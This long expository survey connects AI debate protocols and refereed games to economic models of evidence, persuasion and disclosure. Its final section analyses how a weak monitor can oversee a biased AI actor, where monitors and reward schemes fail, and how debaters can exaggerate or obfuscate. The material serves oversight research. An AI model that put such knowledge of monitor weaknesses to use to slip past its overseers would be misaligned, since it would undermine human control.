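If the tree is deep, the judge has to limit ρᵈ, not just ρ. In the obfuscated argument with a million leaves, Alice splits each claim into two that must both be true, so ρ is only 2. But the tree has 20 levels, so ρᵈ is 2²⁰, or about a million.

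If Alice's answer is correct, and she has a tree within the limits and can answer every sub-claim in it, she always wins by being honest. This gives a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate:

| | Prover-estimator debate | Li and colleagues' protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What Bob does | Estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true | Picks sub-claims at random, using the weights |
| Where the guarantee applies | On average, over many questions | On every question |
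| Type of equilibrium | Stackelberg: Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's | Dominant strategies: honesty works whatever the opponent does |

The guarantee doesn't cover true claims that lack a suitable tree. Suppose exactly 50 of 99 papers support a conclusion. An honest Alice loses at once because ρ is 50. She might do better by marking 66 papers as supportive, since Bob would pick one of the 16 mislabeled ones only 24% of the time. The judge has given someone with a true but marginal case a reason to exaggerate, as did the car buyer who accepted only "excellent" test results. But repeated debates would probably expose the exaggeration, and the judge would then reject a true claim.

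### Why no protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues prove a nearly matching lower bound. Suppose every split in a tree with d levels has a sensitivity of at least ρ when all the answers are correct. A checker that gives the right verdict with probability 1 − δ, whatever people's judgments are, must obtain at least (1 − 2δ)ρᵈ of those judgments. For 99% reliability with ρ = 4 and three levels, the minimum is 63 judgments. If all 99 sub-claims in each split must be true, the minimum is about 951,000, or 98% of the leaves.

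The theorem treats the judge and an honest Bob as a single checker. This checker sees the whole tree, talks freely with Alice and can choose each question based on earlier answers.

Sensitivities multiply from level to level, so the whole tree has a sensitivity of at least ρᵈ. The proof can therefore use the weights on blocks to choose a random block of leaves that would overturn the main claim, while giving each leaf at most a 1/ρᵈ chance of being in the block. If the checker asks m questions, its average chance of looking inside the block is at most m/ρᵈ. For at least one block, the chance must be no higher than this average, and a checker that doesn't look inside that block can't tell whether it contains errors.

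This bound depends on two assumptions. First, each leaf must be a different question, since one judgment would be enough if all 99 sub-claims were the same. Second, human judgment must be a black box that the debaters and the judge can only query. In the prime-counting debate, Bob could calculate which range was wrong, so the judge needed to check only one leaf. The single-prover protocol for oracles that follow a low-degree polynomial also needs only one query, because the polynomial links each answer to the others.

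Li and colleagues conclude that better protocols must relax the black-box assumption. They doubt that the methods behind IP = PSPACE could help, because those methods would require someone to "read the code" of human judgment. They leave open whether some weaker assumption about people's answers would be enough.

### Evidence that exists and errors that are common

Economists' conditions on evidence are about which messages exist in each state. Refutability, for example, requires that for every false claim, some advocate has evidence against it. In *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023), a sender privately chooses what evidence to collect, and one condition ensures that he always has a message that reports exactly what he found, although he can't prove which test he ran.

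A condition of this kind doesn't distinguish between an argument that 50 of 99 papers support a conclusion and an argument that 66 do. If the conclusion lacks majority support, at least one of the papers Alice names doesn't support it, and Bob can refute her by showing that paper. But if she names 50 papers, there may be only one bad one, and Bob has a 2% chance of picking it at random. If she names 66, at least 17 must be bad, and his chance is at least 26%. An economist's advocate already knows which papers are bad, so one is as useful to him as 17. For an advocate who has to search, the proportion matters. (This comparison follows from the definitions and is not a published theorem.)

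Some economists do study random checks. Carroll and Egorov consider a receiver who can verify only one of several facts, and work out exactly when she can learn everything. She can if the sender's payoff is submodular, which roughly means that the sender gains less from convincing her of one good fact when she already thinks well of the others. She can't if the payoff is strictly supermodular, so that the sender gains more in that situation. An argument in which every sub-claim must be true loosely resembles the supermodular case, because no sub-claim is worth anything without the rest. But Carroll and Egorov's condition is about what the sender gains, while ρ is about how the truth of a claim depends on its parts.

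Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, consider a home exam in which students report their own scores and the teacher can call in a few of them for a check. They ask how many students the teacher must check to make honesty a dominant strategy and never penalize honest students. Li and colleagues' protocol gives an honest Alice the same two guarantees when her argument tree is within the limits. But the teacher checks separate claims by many people, while Bob has to find errors in one person's connected argument.

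### Proofs and bodies of evidence

Long deductive proofs fail the stability condition because every step has to be correct. If Alice lists the 1,000 steps of a proof as sub-claims, ρ is 1,000. She can reduce ρ to 2 by repeatedly splitting the proof in half, but this takes ten levels, and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Either way, Bob has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a single false step with one random check, and checking at random takes more work than reading the whole proof.

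This doesn't matter if a computer can check the steps, or if Bob can recognize a false one. Barnes hopes for a protocol that would accept a long, unstable argument if the debaters could quickly tell which branch contained any flaw. Neither prover-estimator debate nor Li and colleagues' protocol accepts arguments on that basis.

Li and colleagues consider it natural to require that arguments relying on human judgment survive several errors. Arguments that weigh evidence can meet this requirement, provided that the evidence isn't close to evenly balanced. The requirement is reasonable for a review of research, but less so for a contract or a computer program, where one bad line can change the outcome.

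Brown-Cohen and Irving show that Alice can make an argument stable if each human judgment in it has enough independent evidence behind it. Their method, which goes back to John von Neumann, takes a majority vote over the pieces of evidence. Suppose 25 people judge each of 1,000 clauses in a fair contract, and each judgment has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that the majority is wrong on at least one clause is only about 0.02%.

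The vote doesn't help in Li and colleagues' protocol, because ρ allows for errors that occur together, such as 13 false votes on one clause. This makes ρ 25,000/13, or about 1,900, compared with 1,000 if one person judged each clause. Li and colleagues call their condition equivalent to stability, but this is true only if stability is also defined to allow errors that occur together.

It is still unclear whether people can find independent evidence and recognize that it is independent. Jacob Pfau, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, suggested testing this with the question of whether a certain textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. The debaters can see the textbook's proof, but the judge can't. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau said it was unclear what independent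 evidence would look like here.

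## How hard is it to compute the best persuasion or the best rule for the judge?

The players in an economic model also have calculations to do, and economists usually assume that they do them instantly. There are three separate tasks:

- The advocate chooses which evidence to show.
- The designer of the hearing, who may be the judge herself, chooses which evidence should win.
- The judge works out what to believe from what an advocate showed and withheld.

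The advocate's and the designer's tasks can be infeasible even when a table lists every state and every message. The judge's task can become infeasible when there are too many states to list.

### Choosing which evidence to accept

Hoefer and colleagues study a game in which the judge says yes or no. The advocate always wants a yes, but the judge wants a yes only in certain states, called acceptable states. The advocate sends the judge one of the messages available in the true state.

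Suppose five garages, A to E, lie around a ring road, and a buyer announces which garages' certificates she will accept. There are ten equally likely kinds of car. Five are good, and each has certificates from a different pair of neighboring garages. The other five are bad, and each has a mistaken certificate from a different garage.

If the buyer accepts every certificate, she buys every car and is right half the time. She is also right half the time if she accepts none. No rule does better than accepting only A, B and D. She then buys all five good kinds and three of the five bad ones, so she is right about seven kinds out of ten.

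To buy every good car and as few bad ones as possible, she needs the smallest set of garages that includes at least one from each neighboring pair. If the list of pairs can be arbitrary, finding this set is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard. With five garages she has only 32 rules to compare, but with 100 she has 2¹⁰⁰.

The judge can always be right at least half the time by accepting everything or rejecting everything, whichever is right more often. Hoefer and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee noticeably more than half of the best possible score. It is NP-hard to tell cases where some rule is almost always right from cases where no rule does much better than a coin toss.

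The garage example is easier to approximate because no car has more than two certificates. For such cases, Hoefer and colleagues give an algorithm that uses semidefinite programming, a kind of optimization over vectors, to achieve at least 91% of the best score. They note that, if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, no polynomial-time algorithm can improve on the best use of this technique.

### Choosing a rule for two debaters

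A second debater doesn't make the best rule easier to find. Heckett and Conitzer prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether there is a rule that always picks the right side.

The proof turns a formula into a debate. In some scenarios, the first debater should win and can state either value of one variable. In others, the second debater should win and can point to a clause and a variable in it, while the first can state only values that fail to satisfy that clause. The judge's rule must in effect choose which value of each variable to believe. A perfect rule exists exactly when some choice of values satisfies every clause.

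The judge never gains by tossing a coin when there is one advocate, but she sometimes does when there are two. In one of Heckett and Conitzer's examples, a rule that settles some pairs of arguments by coin toss is wrong 5% of the time, while every rule without coin tosses is wrong at least 5.6% of the time.

These results are about the worst case, and a random rule can be nearly perfect if the right side has many more arguments. In Heckett and Conitzer's minimum-wage debate, the stronger side could choose from 35,960 sets of examples and the weaker side from 70. If each side knows the other's examples, the politician can use this rule:

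1. Highlight about 0.45% of all possible sets at random. The stronger side then has about 162 highlighted sets, and the weaker side usually has none.
2. Let a highlighted set beat an ordinary one.
3. For each pair of highlighted sets, toss a coin in advance to decide which side would win.

The stronger side can almost always find a highlighted set that beats everything the weaker side could show. The chance of a wrong verdict is below 0.004%, compared with about 0.2% for the random ranking described earlier. But the full rule is a table with about 65 million rows and 65 million columns, which the debaters would have to search.

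Given such a table, a computer can calculate a rule's error rate in time polynomial in the table's size. Heckett and Conitzer leave open what to do when a game is too big to write out. Refereed games are already this big, because a short input and the referee's program define an exponentially large game. Working out who should win such a game can be as hard as any problem in PSPACE or EXP, but the provers do this work by playing, so the referee doesn't have to.

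The designer's task is generally easier when the revelation principle holds. Tian and Bergemann et al. both assume imitation is transitive, which favors this easier case. But the possible combinations of an AI system's abilities and aims may be far too numerous to list.

### Choosing what to show

Hoefer and colleagues also let the advocate announce in advance how he will choose his evidence. The judge knows this plan and says yes if, given the message she receives, the state is at least as likely to be acceptable as not.

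Suppose a dealer has nine cars, each certified by one or two of three garages, A, B and C. Each garage has certified one good car that the other two have not. Three bad cars have certificates from both A and B, and three more from both B and C. The dealer must show one certificate for each car.

His best plan is to give up on garage B. He shows certificate A for one bad car, C for another and B for the other four. The buyer then accepts certificates A and C, each of which covers one good car and one bad one, and the dealer sells four cars. He can't get her to accept both A and B, because the three bad cars that have both certificates would outnumber the two good ones. So he needs the largest set of garages in which no two are neighbors. This is the independent set problem, which is also NP-hard.

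Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee the advocate much more than 1/n of the best achievable chance of a yes, where n is the number of states. The judge's factor of two is far better, partly because of how the two problems are scored. The judge can always be right half the time, whereas an advocate with a bad plan may never get a yes.

The dealer's problem becomes easy if he may also show nothing. He shows no certificates for the three good cars and three of the bad ones, and shows certificates for the other three. The buyer accepts only the cars without certificates, so the dealer sells six. He can't sell more, because at least half of the cars she accepts must be good.

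Silence doesn't help the designer in the same way. Her task becomes easy under a condition called foresight, which requires every acceptable state to have a message that is hardest to imitate. Any unacceptable state where that message is available must also have all the acceptable state's other messages. Normal evidence always meets this condition.

| Available evidence | The judge's best rule | The advocate's best plan |
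|---|---|---|
| Any pattern | NP-hard to guarantee much more than 1/2 of the best score | NP-hard to guarantee much more than 1/n of the best score |
| At most two messages per state | At least 91% of the best score in polynomial time | As hard as the general case |
| Silence always possible | As hard as the general case | Polynomial time |
| Foresight | Polynomial time | As hard as the general case |
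| Any true statement about the state | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |

Hoefer and colleagues showed how to find an equilibrium in polynomial time when neither side can commit to a plan. But a game may have several equilibria, and Glazer and Rubinstein proved that one of them gives the judge the same payoff as her best rule. Finding her best equilibrium is therefore as hard as finding that rule.

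### Choosing facts that persuade

*When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) considers an advocate who can show a judge any selection of true facts. Each fact rules out some states, and the judge updates on the facts shown without considering why the advocate chose them. The problem is to decide whether some selection would raise the judge's probability for a claim to a given threshold.

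For example, 16 people are equally likely to have committed a crime. Three belong to a gang, twelve belong to four innocent groups of three, and one is a loner. The prosecutor wants the jury to blame the gang and has three clues:

- Clue P clears groups 1 and 2 and one gang member.
- Clue Q clears groups 2 and 3 and another gang member.
- Clue R clears groups 3 and 4 and the last gang member.

| Clues shown | Suspects left | Chance that the gang is guilty |
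|---|---|---|
| None | 3 gang members, 13 others | 19% |
| P | 2 gang members, 7 others | 22% |
| P and R | 1 gang member, the loner | 50% |
| P, Q and R | The loner | 0% |

Wojtowicz concludes that the problem is NP-complete, so a persuasive selection is hard to find but easy to check. The printed proof contains an error. It starts from the exact cover problem, in which the goal is to choose sets that together include every item exactly once. The proof assumes that if no item belongs to all the chosen sets, then no two of them overlap. This is false for {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, which have no item common to all three even though every pair overlaps. In the cases that the proof constructs, showing every fact is always a best choice, so no search is necessary.

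The theorem is still true, and the crime example suggests a way to repair the proof, though this repair has not been published. If the innocent groups are large enough, the prosecutor's best strategy is to clear all of them with as few clues as possible, because each clue also clears a gang member. This is the set cover problem, which is NP-complete.

Wojtowicz suggests that the gap between finding and checking helps explain why people accept framings they didn't think of, even when all the facts are public. The theorem explains the persuader's effort better than the listener's acceptance. A juror can easily confirm that clues P and R leave two suspects, but this doesn't show that the selection is fair. The two clues are a witness that some selection makes the gang look 50% likely to be guilty, not that the gang is guilty. If clue Q is public, she can apply all three clues almost as easily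 as two, without searching, so her failure to do so needs another explanation, such as limited attention.

Complexity may explain more when there are too many states to list, a case the theorem doesn't cover. Suppose 100 yes-or-no traits describe a suspect, and each clue is a clause such as "tall or left-handed". Deciding whether any description fits all the clues is the satisfiability problem. A juror who can't combine the clues herself may well accept someone else's account of what they imply.

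### An election that contains a two-prover game

Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti (2020), in *Public Bayesian Persuasion*, use interactive proofs to show that persuading many people at once is computationally hard. In Bayesian persuasion, the advocate commits to a plan for what to announce in each state, and the audience knows the plan. He doesn't need hard evidence.

In a small example, a candidate holds position A, B or C with equal probability, and three voters each like a different one. A voter values the candidate at 1 if she likes his position and −1 if she doesn't, and values his rival at −1/4. Without further information, every voter values the candidate at −1/3 and supports the rival. If the campaign reveals his position, he gets one vote. The campaign can do better by randomly choosing one of the two positions he doesn't hold and ruling it out. After "not A", for example, the voters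 who like B and C each value him at 0, which is more than they value the rival, so he gets two votes out of three.

In a larger election, the campaign must find beliefs that would win enough votes. Each voter supports the candidate if a weighted sum of probabilities is large enough, so the campaign wants probabilities that satisfy as many linear inequalities as possible. Castiglioni and colleagues use a reduction from free games to prove that this problem is hard.

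A free game has a verifier, Arthur, and two provers, both called Merlin, who cooperate because they win or lose together. The Merlins can agree on a plan beforehand but can't talk during the game. Arthur sends each of them an independent random question.

*AM with Multiple Merlins* (Aaronson, Impagliazzo and Moshkovitz, 2014) uses such a game to check whether a formula with three variables per clause is satisfiable. Arthur first rewrites the formula so that, if it is unsatisfiable, every assignment fails a fixed fraction of its clauses. He then asks one Merlin for values that satisfy a random batch of clauses, and the other for the values of a random batch of variables. He accepts if the clauses hold and the Merlins agree on every variable that appears in both batches. For a formula of size n, batches of roughly √n give a reasonable chance of a shared variable, for the same reason that a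 group of 23 people has an even chance of containing two with the same birthday.

Castiglioni and colleagues turn a variant of this game into an election:

- The states represent the Merlins' possible answers, so a belief about the state encodes a plan for both Merlins.
- Large blocs of voters support the candidate only if the belief gives nearly equal weight to every question, as Arthur does.
- Each remaining voter represents one possible answer to one question, and supports the candidate only if that answer agrees often enough with the other Merlin's answers.

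If the formula is satisfiable, the campaign can win with certainty. If it isn't, the campaign can't get enough votes whatever the voters believe. So even a rough approximation to the best plan would show whether the formula is satisfiable. This is still true if voters will follow advice that leaves them slightly worse off.

The lower bound assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that satisfiability takes roughly 2ⁿ steps. A table of the free game has about N = 2^√n entries. Solving the game must then take about N^(log N) steps, because N^(log N) = (2^√n)^√n = 2ⁿ. This grows faster than any polynomial in N but much more slowly than an exponential. Castiglioni and colleagues give an algorithm for persuasion that takes about this long.

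The Merlins cooperate, whereas the provers in a refereed game oppose each other, so this does not link persuasion to refereed games. Both Merlins' plans are encoded in the belief that a single advocate wants to create, so neither Merlin represents an advocate or a voter. The same applies to Hoefer and colleagues' proof about the judge's best rule, because it starts from Label Cover, a problem that is another way of describing a game with two cooperating provers.

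### What the judge must work out

Economic theory usually assumes that the judge can make any inference, however much computation it takes. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) considers an advocate who shows a series of good and bad results in order and can stop early. In equilibrium, he shows at least the results up to the last point where the lead of good over bad is largest. If his results are good, good, bad, good, bad, bad, the lead is largest after the second and fourth results, so he shows at least four. The judge must then consider every longer record that would have led the advocate to stop at the same point.

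An economist could do some of this work for the judge. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) gives an algorithm that finds equilibrium outcomes by computing a "burden of proof", the amount of data an advocate must show to produce a given belief. With a table of these burdens, the judge would only have to look up the answer.

Complexity theorists limit the judge's computing time, but recent models of imperfect judges don't. *Irrationality as a mean of regularization in Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) represents bounded rationality by adding a penalty term to the judge's optimization problem. The judge in *Bayesian Persuasion with a Risk-Conscious Receiver* (2026) has a different attitude to risk but still optimizes perfectly.

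A referee, by contrast, follows a polynomial-time rule and needs no beliefs about the provers' strategies. It can compare two Sudoku grids without considering why a prover chose either one. In some economic results, the judge needs to do equally little. The following assessment comes from the models' definitions and is not a published theorem.

| Economic result | What the judge must do | Does it survive if she can compute only a little? |
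|---|---|---|
| Opposed advocates correct a naive arbitrator | Understand a certificate | Yes |
| The judge believes a claim until someone refutes it | Compare a document with a claim | Yes |
| The best rule for a debate with limited evidence | Apply the announced rule | Yes, if someone else can find it and state it briefly |
| Partial disclosure when some advocates have no evidence | Work out when informed advocates stay silent | Only if this calculation is manageable |
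| Full disclosure to a skeptical buyer | Find the worst state that fits the evidence | Only if this search is manageable |

Suppose a car has five parts arranged in a circle, and its price depends on how many of them work. A test of two neighboring parts shows only that at least one of them works. If the seller proves this for all five pairs, a skeptical buyer should assume that only three parts work, since two working parts could explain at most four of the tests. Finding the smallest number of working parts that fits the tests is the garage problem again, and it is NP-hard when the number of parts and the list of tests are arbitrary.

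A rival dealer can do the search for her, even if he knows no more about the car than she does. He lists a few parts that could be the only ones working, and she checks that the list includes at least one part from every test. He wants her to offer a low price, so he has a reason to find the shortest list he can. If he can't find the shortest one, she may offer too much.

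## What does each theory assume about incentives and commitment?

The rival dealer searches for a short list only because he benefits from a low price, and the buyer gains only if she acts on what he finds. Refereed games meet both conditions by definition, since the provers want opposite verdicts and the referee follows its protocol. Economists have to ask in each case what the advocates want and whether the judge will keep her word.

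### Guarantees and equilibria

Soundness requires a false claim to fail whatever its defender does, whereas an equilibrium only requires each party's behavior and beliefs to be consistent. The same game may have another equilibrium in which the judge does worse.

*Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (Gieczewski and Titova, 2026) gives an example with a voter and a centrist incumbent. Conditions are equally likely to favor left-wing or right-wing policies, and the incumbent knows which they favor. He can prove it or say nothing, and he cares only about re-election. The voter's payoff is 1 if she elects the challenger who suits the conditions, 0 if she elects the other challenger and 0.9 if she keeps the incumbent.

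In one equilibrium, the incumbent always stays silent. Either challenger would give the voter an expected payoff of only 0.5, so she re-elects him.

In another equilibrium, the voter learns the truth. She takes silence to mean that conditions favor the right, and elects the right-wing challenger. The incumbent loses whatever he does, so he may as well prove the truth when conditions favor the left and stay silent when they favor the right. Her reading of silence is then correct, and her payoff is 1.

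But her rule in this second equilibrium isn't sound. If conditions favor the left and the incumbent stays silent anyway, she elects the wrong challenger and gets 0, and it costs him nothing. The most she can guarantee herself against every possible incumbent is 0.9, by re-electing him whenever he is silent. (This comparison follows from the definitions and is not a published result.)

Gieczewski and Titova find the revealing equilibrium implausible for a different reason. The incumbent could announce that he will say nothing in either case, so the voter should infer nothing from his silence. He gains from this announcement whatever the conditions are, so she has reason to believe it. Their test, coalition-proofness, rules out equilibria that such announcements would undo, and only the silent equilibrium passes it in this game. They note that economists often select the equilibrium that is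 best for the judge, which here is the revealing one.

In a refereed game, the referee's rule is fixed and the two provers' interests are exactly opposed, so the provers play a zero-sum game. Each prover's chance of winning is therefore the same in every equilibrium, and an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least that chance whatever the other prover does. Either property can fail when the judge is a player with her own beliefs.

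### When a promise helps the judge

Unlike a referee, a person may announce a rule and later prefer to break it. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2015) shows when this matters, using the example of a dean who wants to pay each professor what the professor is worth.

Suppose half the professors are worth $60,000 and have no evidence. The other half are worth $30,000 and have a rejection letter from a journal, which they can hide. Those with a letter want a salary as close as possible to $50,000, because a higher one would bring duties they dislike. If the dean can't commit, everyone stays silent and he pays them all $45,000, which is $15,000 too little for half of them and $15,000 too much for the other half.

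The dean does better by promising $30,000 to anyone who shows a letter and $75,000 to anyone who doesn't. A professor with a letter is $20,000 from his ideal salary if he shows it and $25,000 away if he hides it, so he shows it. The dean now makes an error only on the half without letters, whom he overpays by $15,000 each. But once a professor shows no letter, the dean knows he is worth $60,000 and would like to pay him that. If professors expect the dean to do so, those with letters will hide them again.

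Now suppose every professor wants more money. Half have no evidence and are worth $60,000, a quarter have an acceptance letter and are worth $90,000, and a quarter have a rejection letter and are worth $30,000. Without commitment, those with an acceptance letter show it and get $90,000. The rest stay silent and get their average value, $50,000.

The dean can't improve on this by making a promise. To get professors to reveal a rejection letter, the dean would have to pay at least as much for the letter as for silence, even though professors with a letter are worth less. Professors with no evidence are worth more than $50,000, but they still couldn't prove it if the dean made a promise.

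Hart and colleagues prove that commitment makes no difference under these conditions:

- The advocate can show all his evidence, and if he can pass as someone else, he can also pass as anyone that person could.
- He wants as high a reward as possible, whatever he knows.
- For any belief the judge holds, one reward is best for her, and her payoff falls steadily as she moves away from it in either direction. (Her payoff must also be a smooth function of the reward.)
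- The advocate reveals everything when he loses nothing by it, and the judge treats unexpected evidence as the whole truth. Hart and colleagues call this truth-leaning.

They give counterexamples for each condition. Truth-leaning is needed to remove bad equilibria. Suppose that 20% of professors have only an acceptance and are worth $102,000, while 5% have both an acceptance and a rejection and are worth $42,000. The dean might suspect that anyone who shows an acceptance is hiding a rejection. If he puts the chance at 70% or more, he will offer at most $60,000, which is what everyone gets when nobody shows anything. So nobody shows anything, and his suspicion is never tested, although only 20% of the professors with an acceptance also have a rejection. Truth-leaning rules this out, because he must take an unexpected acceptance at face value and pay $102,000.

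This theorem lets the judge choose any reward on a continuous scale, so it doesn't cover yes-or-no verdicts. *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games* (Jiang, 2020) shows that a truth-leaning equilibrium may not exist when the judge has finitely many actions. Glazer and Rubinstein's result still applies, so with one advocate and two verdicts, some equilibrium is as good for the judge as her best rule. But a different equilibrium may occur, as in the example of the fixed-price car. Announcing a rule would let the buyer choose the better equilibrium, but it wouldn't get her anything more.

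### Several advocates, and checks that cost something

*Mechanisms with Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) extends the result to several advocates. In its main example, a dean has one post to give to a department. Every department wants the post and has private information about the person it would hire.

Suppose the dean would value the history department's hire at 50 if history showed no evidence, and the physics department's hire at 40 if physics showed none. His best rule is to give the post to history unless physics proves a value above 50, in which case the post goes to whichever department proves the higher value. He would make the same choices even if he hadn't promised to follow this rule, because he always picks the hire he expects to be better.

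The theorem has four main conditions:

- Evidence is normal, so each advocate can show everything at once.
- What one advocate knows is statistically independent of what the others know.
- All types of an advocate rank the outcomes in the same order or in exactly the reverse order.
- The judge's payoff is a sum of the advocates' payoffs, each with a weight that depends only on that advocate's information. (She may also have preferences of her own about the outcome.)

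When these conditions hold, the judge needs neither commitment nor coin tosses. The advocates also don't need to know anything about each other's evidence, and it doesn't matter whether they speak in turn or at the same time.

Two AI debaters who have read the same contract don't satisfy the independence condition, because they have the same information. Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that when information is correlated, the judge can do better by using one advocate's report to discipline another. Debate depends on using reports this way, so their theorem doesn't show that the judge in a debate can do without commitment.

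A further difficulty is that testing a leaf of an argument takes effort, while reading a letter takes the dean none. If the prime-counting debate works as intended, Alice's figures are always correct. A judge who is confident of this has no reason to test the last range, but if she stops testing, Alice has no reason to be accurate. A referee tests the leaf because its protocol requires it, whereas a human judge would need some way to commit herself to testing. (This argument follows from the two models and is not a published theorem.) Ben-Porath and colleagues use their evidence model to find the best rules for some problems with costly checks, but they caution that not all their results carry over.

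### When a promise helps the advocate

An advocate may also gain from commitment, as in Bayesian persuasion. In the best-known example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Before learning the facts, the prosecutor commits to recommending conviction for every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Half of the defendants he recommends convicting are then guilty, so the judge follows his advice and convicts 60% of all defendants.

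Titova and Zhang ask when an advocate with verifiable messages can do as well without commitment as with it. This prosecutor can't, because once he knows that a defendant is innocent, he prefers to always send the message that leads to conviction, rather than send it three times in seven. The judge would then stop convicting on that message, and only the guilty 30% would be convicted.

But suppose that the innocent fall into seven recognizable groups, each making up 10% of defendants. For 60% of defendants, the prosecutor can truthfully say "guilty, or in group 1, 2 or 3". Half of these defendants are guilty, so in one equilibrium the judge convicts them all. The prosecutor can't say the same of defendants in the other four groups, because it would be false.

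Titova and Zhang prove that an advocate can match the payoff he would get with commitment if and only if some optimal plan leads to one action in each state and never leaves him worse off than revealing that state would. Such a plan always exists if the judge has two actions and the states form a continuous range.

More detailed evidence, even if nobody can forge it, can therefore help an advocate mislead the judge. A sound rule would never convict on the prosecutor's statement, because that statement is also true of some innocent people.

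### Paying provers for correct answers

Refereed games are zero-sum, but economists also study advocates who are partly on the same side, such as the contractors who both wanted to replace the bridge, and advocates whose aims the judge doesn't know. Pablo Azar and Silvio Micali introduced some of this flexibility about incentives to complexity theory in 2012 with rational proofs. *Structural Complexity of Rational Interactive Proofs* (Musatov and Potapov, 2023) describes the prover in this model as maximizing its expected reward, and as neither honest nor malicious. Slides for the talk *Rational Proofs* contrast a "computation view", in which a proof guarantees that information is correct, with an "economics view", in which incentives do.

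The method sets payments using a scoring rule, which is designed to reward honest forecasts. For example, the referee might want to know what fraction of assignments satisfy a formula.

1. The prover states a fraction p.
2. The referee picks one assignment at random and checks it.
3. It pays 1 − (1 − p)² if the assignment satisfies the formula and 1 − p² if it doesn't.

If the true fraction is q, stating p instead lowers the prover's expected reward by (p − q)², so the prover does best by telling the truth. For example, half of the assignments satisfy F2, so a prover that states one-half expects a reward of 0.75, while one that states three-quarters expects about 0.69. The referee gets the answer to a counting problem from one message and one check. Rational proofs are especially powerful when there are few rounds. With polynomially many rounds, they decide only the problems in PSPACE, the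 same as ordinary interactive proofs.

The incentive can be tiny, though. If a formula with 100 variables has exactly one satisfying assignment, a prover that claims there are none loses only 1/2²⁰⁰. Theorists measure the strength of the incentive with the utility gap. A protocol with a utility gap of u still works if the provers ignore losses of 1/u. If the gap is constant or polynomial in the input's length, wrong answers therefore reduce a prover's payoff noticeably. The counting protocol works only for provers that respond to exponentially small losses, which would probably be too small to affect an AI's training.

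*Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2017) studies several provers that each maximize their own payment. Its example is the problem of coloring the points of a network with three colors so that no two linked points share a color. The first prover says whether this is possible. If it says yes, it must supply a coloring, and the second prover either approves the coloring or identifies a link whose ends share a color. The verifier looks only at the two ends of that link.

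| What happens | First prover gets | Second prover gets |
|---|---|---|
| The first says it is impossible | $1 | Not consulted |
| The second approves the coloring | $2 | $1 |
| The second points to a real error | $0 | $2 |
| The second points to a link that is correct | $2 | $0 |

The second prover earns most by approving a valid coloring and exposing a faulty one. The first prover knows this, so it supplies a coloring if one exists and otherwise admits that there is none. The second prover is paid for agreeing with a correct answer, whereas Bob in cross-examination has to attack Alice even when she is right.

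Chen and colleagues prove that with a polynomial utility gap, such protocols decide exactly P^NEXP, the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with a NEXP oracle. This class contains EXP, the limit for opposed provers with perfect recall, and is strictly larger unless EXP equals NEXP. With a constant gap, the algorithm can make only a constant number of oracle queries.

The extra power depends on stronger assumptions about the provers. A refereed game only needs the prover on the correct side to play well, and the other can do anything. In the coloring protocol, both provers must respond to payment, and they must not make deals with each other. If they could, they would have the second prover approve a faulty coloring, because together they collect $3 when it does and $2 when it exposes the error.

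### Choosing an AI's rewards

Economists usually take what people want as given and ask which rules or payments would work. AI developers can also set the rewards that shape a system in training. Bergemann and colleagues note that these rewards needn't cost money and have no natural upper limit. In a debate, a developer therefore tries to create opposed interests, but could choose other payoffs.

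In an example from Bergemann and colleagues, two agents should each choose a number equal to the true state, θ. Their biases may be equal and opposite but of unknown size. Without rewards, one might choose θ − 0.3 and the other θ + 0.3. The designer offers rewards that depend on the difference between the two choices, which reveals the size of the biases, and the rewards then cancel them. One version would bring these choices to within 0.03 of θ, and others come as close as the designer likes. But she has to know how the two biases are related. If each could be anything, this construction would fail.

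Another example has a weak monitor overseeing a strong actor. The state θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the human's loss is the squared distance between the actor's choice and θ. The actor sees θ but prefers θ + b. The monitor can't see θ, but it can see b, perhaps by reading the actor's reasoning. The monitor is biased too, and prefers θ + w. The human can give it one of three powers:

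- **Approval.** It lets the actor choose freely or imposes a default of 1/2.
- **Permissions.** It decides which choices the actor may make, for example by setting a cap.
- **Rewards.** It sets a reward for each choice. It can then make the actor choose exactly θ + w.

With w = 0.1, Bergemann and colleagues' formulas give these losses for the human:

| The monitor's power | Unbiased actor (b = 0) | Biased actor (b = 0.3) |
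|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0 | 0.090 |
| Permissions | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The monitor always prefers more power, but the human doesn't always want to give it more. If the chance that the actor is biased is below about 9%, she should grant only approval. Permissions are best between about 9% and 12%, and above that she should let the monitor set rewards.

The human can do better still by giving the monitor a fixed menu of reward schedules. Each schedule cancels one possible value of the monitor's bias, b, and also permits two extreme choices, such as 1.8, with rewards that tempt the actor only if the monitor has misreported b. If the monitor understates b by 0.1 to get the outcome it prefers, the actor will choose 1.8 whenever θ is above 0.9, and the monitor's expected loss will rise from 0.010 to about 0.056. The monitor therefore reports b truthfully, and the actor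 chooses θ. She needs to know only an upper limit on b.

However, this scheme is fragile. If an honest monitor underestimates b by 0.05, the actor makes the extreme choice 5% of the time and the human loses about 0.036, which is more than if a monitor with w = 0.1 and the same error set the rewards freely.

The model also assumes that the actor adds the reward to its own preferences at full weight. If the actor gave the reward only half that weight, the monitor's rewards would produce only half of the intended correction. The actor with b = 0.3 would choose θ + 0.2, and the human's loss would be 0.04 instead of 0.01.

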